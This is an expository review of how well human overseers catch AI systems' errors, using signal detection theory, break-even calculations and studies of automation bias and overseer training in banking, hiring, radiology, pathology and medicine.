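The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 0.50 gives 0, 0.84 gives about 1, and 0.16 gives about −1. Sensitivity, *d'* ("d prime", unrelated to the delay *d* in the inequality drawn from Wiener), is the distance between the clerk's average suspicion of wrong decisions and her average suspicion of right ones. If *d'* is 0, she can't tell them apart any better than chance. The criterion, *c*, is the position of her line relative to the midpoint between those averages. She is reluctant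 to call a decision wrong if *c* is positive and quick to do so if it is negative. These interpretations assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of decision.

A clerk's accuracy may improve because she has learned to recognise bad decisions (her sensitivity) or because she has become more or less willing to override decisions (her criterion). Accuracy alone would not show which had changed. A manager who wants to help her needs to know, because better information may raise her sensitivity, while new instructions may only move her criterion.

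### When overrides add more errors than they remove

Suppose the bank's system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A hasty clerk reviews them with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. She corrects 35 of the 50 wrong decisions, but she also overrides 95 of the 950 right ones. The bank ends up with 110 errors, 15 that she missed and 95 that she introduced, compared with 50 without her review.

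A careful clerk has the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.02. She also corrects 35 wrong decisions but spoils only 19 correct ones, so errors fall from 50 to 34.

We can find the break-even point by letting *e* be the system's error rate. Out of all decisions, the clerk corrects a share *eH* and spoils a share (1 − *e*)*F*. She reduces the number of errors only if *eH* is greater than (1 − *e*)*F*, or, after rearranging, if

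*H*/*F* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The hasty clerk's ratio of hits to false alarms is 7 and the careful clerk's is 35.

The right-hand side grows as the system improves. If both clerks keep the same hit and false-alarm rates, their effect on 1,000 decisions is as follows.

| System's error rate | *H*/*F* needed to break even | Errors with no clerk | Errors with the careful clerk | Errors with the hasty clerk |
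|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 200 | 76 | 140 |
| 5% | 19 | 50 | 34 | 110 |
| 1% | 99 | 10 | 23 | 102 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 | 20 | 100 |

A more accurate system therefore needs a more discerning overseer. The same careful clerk improves a system that is wrong 5% of the time but makes one that is wrong 1% of the time worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this in practice. In its trial, physicians and final-year medical students using an AI system that was right 90% of the time were right only about 81% of the time.

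The hasty clerk could try to compensate by overriding less often. Her sensitivity (*d'*) is about 1.81, against 2.58 for the careful clerk. If it stays the same but she lowers her false-alarm rate to 0.02, her hit rate falls to about 0.40, so she corrects 20 wrong decisions but spoils 19 right ones. She does best by overriding a decision only when, given everything she can see, it is more likely to be wrong than right. She would then override about 17 decisions in 1,000 and leave about 44 errors. A manager who saw her correct only 12 of the 50 wrong decisions might accuse her of automation bias and tell her to be more critical, which would make the results worse.

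The bank could also change which decisions the clerk reviews. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 decisions are borderline and 20 of those are wrong. If the hasty clerk reviews only these, she needs a ratio of 4 and has 7. She corrects 14 decisions and spoils 8, so even her review leaves fewer errors. Overseers may also prefer to work this way. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers. Many went through every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about approaches such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. But errors outside the chosen cases go unreviewed, and a system can make serious mistakes in cases that don't look borderline.

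The rule so far counts every mistake equally. Let *M* be the cost of leaving a wrong output in place and *S* the cost of overriding a right one. Oversight then reduces the total cost if

*H*/*F* > [(1 − *e*)/*e*] × (*S*/*M*).

If leaving a wrong decision in place does ten times as much harm as overturning a right one, the threshold at a 5% error rate falls from 19 to 1.9, and the hasty clerk becomes worth having. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* gives the example of pill dispensing, where a false alarm may cause a minor disruption but a miss may send a patient home with the wrong pills.

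Such a large difference in harm between a missed error and a false alarm is most plausible when the false alarm leads to a second check instead of a final decision. A pharmacist who wrongly suspects a bottle can look again. But if the clerk's override is final, an applicant she wrongly refuses loses as much as one the computer wrongly refuses. Organisations can therefore reduce the harm from an overseer's false alarms by letting her refer doubtful cases to somebody else, provided that person has time for them.

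### Interfaces that shift the criterion

An interface's design can affect the threshold people use when making a judgment. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this with 290 participants in Britain, who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them misleading. A control group worked without AI. The other four groups had help that Benk and Miller prepared with GPT-4 and calibrated to be right 70% of the time. The first received only a recommendation, the second a recommendation with an explanation, and the third a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives. The fourth could explore the evidence with the AI but received no recommendation. Everyone did ten training puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without it.

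Benk and Miller found no significant difference between the groups in overall accuracy or sensitivity. The groups did differ in their criterion, which is how much evidence they needed before saying that a theme was present. All three groups with recommendations needed less evidence than the control group, and the shift was largest, at 0.34, in the group with explanations. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the control group in criterion, but it was the slowest, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle against 28.9 seconds for people given only a recommendation.

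A hit in this experiment meant correctly finding a theme, not catching an AI error. The results show that recommendations can change how much evidence people demand, but not whether overseers of a real system would miss more errors. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, which assumes that the unassisted criterion was better. They estimated that criterion at 1.16, meaning that people without AI were very reluctant to say a theme was present. If about half of the puzzles contained the theme and both kinds of mistake mattered equally, the best criterion would be 0, so the recommendations may have moved people in the right direction. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but they base this on differences in task knowledge among lay participants, which is weak evidence about radiologists or judges.

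Their main point is still sound. A test of accuracy can hide a change in the criterion, and the bank example shows how much that can matter. Suppose a new screen makes the hasty clerk more suspicious and lowers her criterion by 0.34. Her hit rate rises from 70% to 81% and her false-alarm rate from 10% to 17%. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong decisions, her accuracy would rise only from 80% to 82%. In her job, where only 5% of decisions are wrong, she would leave 174 errors in every 1,000 decisions instead of 110.

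Designers cannot assume that more information about an AI system's work will make an overseer more trusting. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used five language models in place of human overseers to check restaurant recommendations from an AI assistant. They varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work. The evidence of any mistake was always visible, and the overseers caught nearly every error whatever the assistant claimed. But when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the overseers wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came with no account of the assistant's steps and 60% of those that came with a detailed one. Their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones changed little, so most of the increase came from a greater readiness to reject. This shift was concentrated in three of the five models,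 and the study tested no people, so human overseers might respond differently.

Chen and colleagues assumed that half of the recommendations were wrong and calculated that the detailed account would be worth having only if a missed error did about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 5% were wrong, as at the bank, a missed error would have to do about 285 times as much harm, given the same rates of error detection and false alarms. An organisation that tests its overseers on an even mix of right and wrong outputs may therefore choose an interface that works badly in ordinary use.

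### What the model leaves out

Signal detection theory describes the overseer's judgment but not whether it came in time to prevent the damage. The calculations above also assume that overriding a wrong decision makes it right. This is true of a yes-or-no decision, but a radiologist who rejects a wrong report still has to write a correct one. If her replacements are right only a fraction *r* of the time, she corrects a fraction *rH* of the errors instead of *H*, and she needs a lower false-alarm rate to break even.

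The example also assumes that the clerks never tire. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, which discusses the crews of armoured vehicles, says that people are not well suited to monitoring for infrequent signals, particularly after disrupted sleep. This makes the problem with accurate systems worse than the table suggests. As a system improves, its errors become rarer, so an overseer has to be more discerning while finding it harder to stay alert.

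An overseer may also see an error but lack the authority to act on it. One assumption EDPS examines is that operators have appropriate means to override a system, and Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. If a clerk must justify every override to an impatient manager, she may let through decisions she believes are wrong. Her records will show a low hit rate and a high criterion, just as they would if she trusted the computer too much. To tell the difference, the bank would have to ask her privately about each decision and compare her answers with what she did. Training might reduce excessive trust, but it would not help a clerk who is afraid of her manager.

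The hardest omission to repair concerns errors that nobody can verify. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, note that standard signal detection theory divides the world into signal and noise with no overlap, but people may disagree about whether an output is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a hiring system that invites four of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which may count as unfair under the provider's chosen standard. Inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, but perhaps no individual rejection was a mistake. Langer and colleagues accept that overseers need a standard of fairness before anyone can count their hits and false alarms. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the provider's standard binds an overseer at the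 organisation using the system. Until someone settles that question, two competent overseers can disagree about whether the same output needs correcting.

Even when everyone agrees on what an error is, the facts needed to identify one may never be known. The bank learns which approved borrowers fail to repay, but not which refused applicants would have repaid. It therefore cannot calculate the clerk's hit rate for wrongful refusals, even by testing her on old applications, because it knows the outcomes only of the loans it made. It could lend to a few refused applicants chosen at random and see whether they repay. A bank can afford to lose some money on bad loans, but a hospital could not withhold treatment at random to find out whether its software had been right to recommend it.

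## Whether overseers catch errors in practice

A bank never discovers which applicants it wrongly refused, but researchers can count such errors by staging decisions about applicants whose performance they already know. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran such an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether people would stop an AI system from discriminating.

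### Biased advice in hiring and lending

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 528 members of the public first acted as applicants. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train random forests, a fairly simple kind of machine-learning model, to predict from personal details which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not receive those two details.

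Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Both AI systems graded every applicant and showed which details had raised or lowered the grade. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

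People followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite this warning. Professionals who worked alone favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce the nationality bias. With the generic AI, people discriminated against women and Italians, so they adopted the AI's bias against women instead of correcting it.

Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe the behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow AI advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the AI. A person can ignore most of a system's advice and still lean slightly toward its bias on every decision, so these findings are compatible. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair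 AI to suit their own preferences. Their results support this only weakly, since people's stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

The researchers later interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, who saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI system, and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, states that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness", but interviews with 13 volunteers cannot establish how often. They do illustrate a problem that better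 error detection would not solve, because an overseer who thinks her job is to serve the company may notice a profitable but discriminatory output and not regard it as an error.

### People with AI against the better of the two

The Joint Research Centre tested one kind of advice on one kind of choice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) covered a wider range of tasks in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all with AI systems that are now old. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

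People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). The first result gives a hospital some reason to think AI helps its doctors. To find out whether its doctors improve on the AI, the hospital also has to measure how the AI performs alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite one group of researchers who found both patterns with the same experimental design. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel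 reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations have most reason to adopt an AI system where it outperforms their staff. Giving people explanations or the AI's level of confidence did not significantly change the results. Nearly all the systems left the final decision to a person, and only three experiments assigned people and AI different parts of the work in advance.

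A trial with a language model fits the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that physicians with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 76% on written cases, while physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians had access to better answers but made little use of them.

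There are good reasons not to conclude that organisations should remove the person. Most of the experiments measured overall accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person who lowers it may still be worth having if she prevents rare but very damaging errors. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The baseline, which is the better of the person or the AI working alone, is also demanding, because an organisation can choose the better one only if it has measured both.

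### Wrong suggestions to medical experts

An average can also hide what happens when the AI is wrong, which is when oversight matters most. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and sort them into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

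When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Every image had a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have read the same 12 images unaided.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without AI. The most experienced readers did not change their ratings. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the comparison makes it more likely that the false alarms changed the inexperienced readers'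 ratings.

A wrong output may also affect what an overseer looks at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers also fixated less on these cases and for less time. A radiologist in this position may never gather the evidence against the AI's output, so telling her to weigh that evidence more carefully would not help.

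In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 28 pathology experts moved towards a working AI system's advice. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown put them under time pressure. The AI, a fairly conventional image-recognition network, was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

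Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a piece of information one has been given. A simple way to describe it here is to treat the expert's final estimate *E* as a weighted average of her own first estimate *I* and the AI's estimate *A*:

*E* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*

The weight an expert gives the AI's estimate is *w*. If *w* is 0, she ignores the AI, and if it is 1, she adopts its estimate. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a slightly more flexible version, in which the weights of the AI's estimate and the expert's own need not add up to 1. With the countdown, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

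Giving the AI's advice nearly half the weight is sensible if the AI is about as good as the expert and makes different mistakes. The experts' average distance from the truth did fall, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But they still moved towards the AI when its advice was poor, though not as far.

A small change in an estimate can matter because a common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Suppose an expert correctly estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. She may send the sample for testing and get a false negative. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert followed the AI from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert followed it from the wrong side to the right one. The AI improved the average estimate, but experts who followed it across the threshold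 ended up on the wrong side slightly more often than on the right one.

The 7% figure understates the risk when a correct expert sees a wrong AI output, because it counts all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. It may also overstate the AI's influence, since some experts would probably have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how many. The countdown did not make these reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, by an average of 28 points compared with 19 without it.

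### What makes errors easier to catch

Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables in companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. The researchers had written the figures and planted the errors. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. One figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

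The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correction takes extra effort. Half of the participants had to enter the right number whenever they rejected a figure. They missed more errors than the other participants but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. The extra work seems to have changed their willingness to reject a figure more than their ability to tell correct figures from incorrect ones.

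Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. But the test favoured anyone who is generally suspicious, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, so where errors are rare they might do no better than the bank's hasty clerk.

Independent information can help people catch errors that they cannot check against a table. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites a promising example from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of a child-welfare hotline by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova. Staff who screened calls saw a computer-generated risk score, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.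 They probably noticed the errors because they had the caller's account and other information about the family, which did not depend on the score.

Overseers also need time to use such information, as the pathologists' larger errors under the countdown suggest, and they need the authority to act on it. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

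None of these studies varied information, ease of checking, time and authority together, so an employer cannot use them to work out how much of one makes up for a lack of another.

### Trust and blame

Having an overseer also affects people who never see the AI system's output. In-Mind describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI tool to plan treatment. One follows the plans automatically, while the other has doctors review them. Many studies have found that people feel more comfortable with AI in such settings when a person is involved. They may assume the doctor will catch mistakes, can explain the decision, or will answer for it if something goes wrong.

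These assumptions may be false. If the doctor approves almost everything, or cannot explain the plan any better than the patient can, her presence raises trust, and may lead more hospitals to adopt the tool, without making the treatment safer. Much of this evidence comes from people reacting to AI they are only imagining, and their attitudes could change as they get used to it. Some of the extra trust is also warranted, because a patient who can persuade a doctor to reconsider has gained something, even if the doctor misses as many errors as she introduces.

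The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the second side effect in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over and so protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that a relief valve had been sent a signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. The operators were blamed for misreading the situation, even though the indicator was misleading.

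Elish worked from a few well-known accidents, so she does not show how often this happens. But her argument explains why appointing an overseer can suit an organisation even if the overseer catches nothing. After a failure, the organisation can blame the overseer, who is often the person with the least power to change the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for the opposite, that people's responsibility match their authority. EDPS similarly warns that adding a person should not be a way to deflect accountability.

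Fear of blame can also change what overseers do. EDPS notes that operators may not override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. However, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that Dratsch proposes reducing automation bias by making users feel accountable for their decisions. Both could be right, because accountability may make a radiologist look harder if she has time to study the image, while a clerk who cannot check a score can only guess which choice is less likely to get her blamed.

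### From experiments to workplaces

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they are likely to be at work. The AI was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms and on more than half of the scored emissions figures. Cancer can also be far more common in experiments than in practice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms given to radiologists had cancer, whereas ordinary screening finds only about five or six cancers per 1,000 women. People who expect frequent errors have reason to stay alert, so experiments may overstate how many errors a bored overseer would catch.

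Low stakes may bias the results the other way. Of the studies in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that suited their work. The survey attributes the bias to many participants having no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. This is plausible but incomplete, since wrong suggestions also misled the radiologists and pathologists, who were experts doing familiar tasks.

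These experiments also used older kinds of AI, or none at all. The hiring advice came from random forests, researchers made up the suggestions for the mammograms and the emissions figures, and even the 2026 pathology study used a conventional image-recognition network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer tools, citing an experiment in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted both the opinions they expressed in their text and the ones they held. People's readiness to follow a plausible suggestion probably doesn't depend much on the technology behind it, since they also followed suggestions that researchers had made up. But checking a long, fluent answer differs from checking a number, so the catch rates in these experiments may not carry over to chatbots.

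Most experiments are also too short to show how people change as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this. They divide the total effect of an AI system at a given time into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

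The immediate effect is what would happen if people used the system for the first time that day. The habituation effect is the difference that their earlier use makes. It is negative if they have grown complacent and positive if they have learned where the system fails. Wang and Baiocchi propose separating the two by introducing the system to different people at different times. They also propose later withdrawing it from some people to show how using it had affected their unaided work.

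The best evidence from a real workplace is encouraging about AI but less informative about oversight. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial called MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same. These were real patients with a rare disease, so the trial avoids two weaknesses of the laboratory studies. But it had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

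## Training overseers and keeping their skills

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists chose the right category more than twice as often as the least experienced. Employers can't give new overseers twenty years of practice, so they offer training, but whether it helps depends on what the overseers don't know.

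An overseer needs to know the task, such as what a tumour looks like on a mammogram, and how the particular system fails, for example that a hiring tool transcribes poor recordings badly. She also needs to know how often, and in what circumstances, she defers to the system by accepting an output she would have rejected on her own. European law includes a duty to support AI literacy, the knowledge and skill needed to use AI systems, judge their outputs and take part in decisions about them. But someone can learn how language models produce text and still know none of what this overseer needs to know.

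### A little AI knowledge and a lot

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look. In most of these ten rounds, after answering, they received advice supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

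Horowitz and Kahn also asked participants about their experience of AI, familiarity with it and factual knowledge of it, and combined the answers into an index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% for people higher up, and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their competence.

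If they are right, a short course could make an overseer more deferential than no course would. But the researchers measured people's AI background instead of assigning it, and people who can program differ from people who can't in many other ways. Few participants scored near the top of the index. The average was 0.23 out of 1, and only 25 answered both factual questions correctly. Switching also isn't always a mistake, because someone who rarely switches rejects good advice as well as bad.

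Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, where AI is part of the curriculum, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had attended university. In the easier rounds, a careful look at the aircraft would settle the question. Across all of these rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. For only the rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

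Training may explain the gap, but so may other differences between the cadets and the public. The cadets were better at the task itself, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. They had also chosen a military career, fewer than half of those invited took part, and they did the task in 2025, three years after the public. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background. But AI background had no significant effect in that analysis, so the study gives little sign that knowing about AI helped the cadets.

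The cadets did pay more attention than the public to evidence about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public switched about equally often in both cases. The cadets seem to have a habit of asking how far a particular system deserves trust, which a course might teach.

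Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and conclude that the cadets were no more willing than the public to accept good advice. This rejection rate is hard to interpret because it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so the person had no reason to change it. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 1,592.

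### Courses, warnings and experience of failure

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with faulty recommendations, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

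The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead doctors who have taken such a course. It does not show whether doctors without the course would have done worse, because the researchers randomised the errors but not the training.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, also gave all their participants, 185 medical students, a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. Students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved.

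*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. The workshop taught 76 pupils how language models work and fail, and gave them practice in checking prompts and answers. Two days later, these pupils and 40 who had not taken it solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, against 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, against 28%. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

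The workshop may partly have made pupils more suspicious in general, because they also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4% against 79.2%). Clerc and colleagues found no significant difference between its effects on good and bad prompts. The clearer change was that pupils rejected prompts more readily, while the evidence that they became better at telling good from bad comes from their judgments of the answers. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. Two days is also too short to show that the habit lasts.

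People may learn more from experiencing a system's failures than from hearing about them. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its diagnoses than the others did, though still not always enough. Because the researchers varied the training, the result is direct evidence that it caused the difference, but a sample of 24 gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

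Warnings have had mixed results. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not stop professionals from following the discriminatory AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more successful trial. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three with planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the ratings of three other kinds of language model. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

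The trial tested both cues together, so its results don't show which one worked, though the traffic light seems more likely. A doctor who knows that a system is right 80% of the time still doesn't know which answers to doubt. If a light turns red on the answers most likely to be wrong, she knows which ones to check. But the hospital has to keep supplying this information for every case, and the doctor may come to defer to the light instead of the system.

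### Knowing one's own tendency to defer

People's self-assessment is well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy. Calibration matters to oversight because, as *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out, two people can produce identical work with AI but understand it very differently, and so differ in how well they can detect its errors.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. Participants who gave themselves higher ratings for technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (correlation 0.21). Across all participants, confidence in an answer only weakly predicted whether it was right, and those who rated their AI literacy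 higher were no better at judging which of their answers were right. One of the researchers, Robin Welsch, suggested in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy might be too technical to help people work well with these systems.

The study with ChatGPT leaves open whether real knowledge of AI improves self-assessment or inflates it. Its participants rated their own understanding, and people who rate one ability generously may well do the same with others. Self-ratings also matched test results poorly in two papers. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three comparisons of self-rated and tested AI literacy and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three came from one research programme, so the figure may not hold everywhere. In *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which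 tested 288 teachers, correlations between the parts of a self-rating and the parts of a test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. An employer who asks staff to rate their own AI skills will therefore not learn much about those skills.

People also underestimate how much they will rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted they would use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but people who did the tasks used it on 47%. For the easy versions, the predicted rate was 20% and the actual rate was 38%.

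None of the courses described here has clearly improved this kind of self-knowledge. The training in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) raised scores on an AI literacy questionnaire compared with an untrained group, but made no significant difference to the items about AI persuasion. Showing each overseer her own record of accepted errors and needless overrides would be more direct, but most jobs don't produce such a record because nobody finds out which outputs were wrong.

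### Bainbridge's ironies

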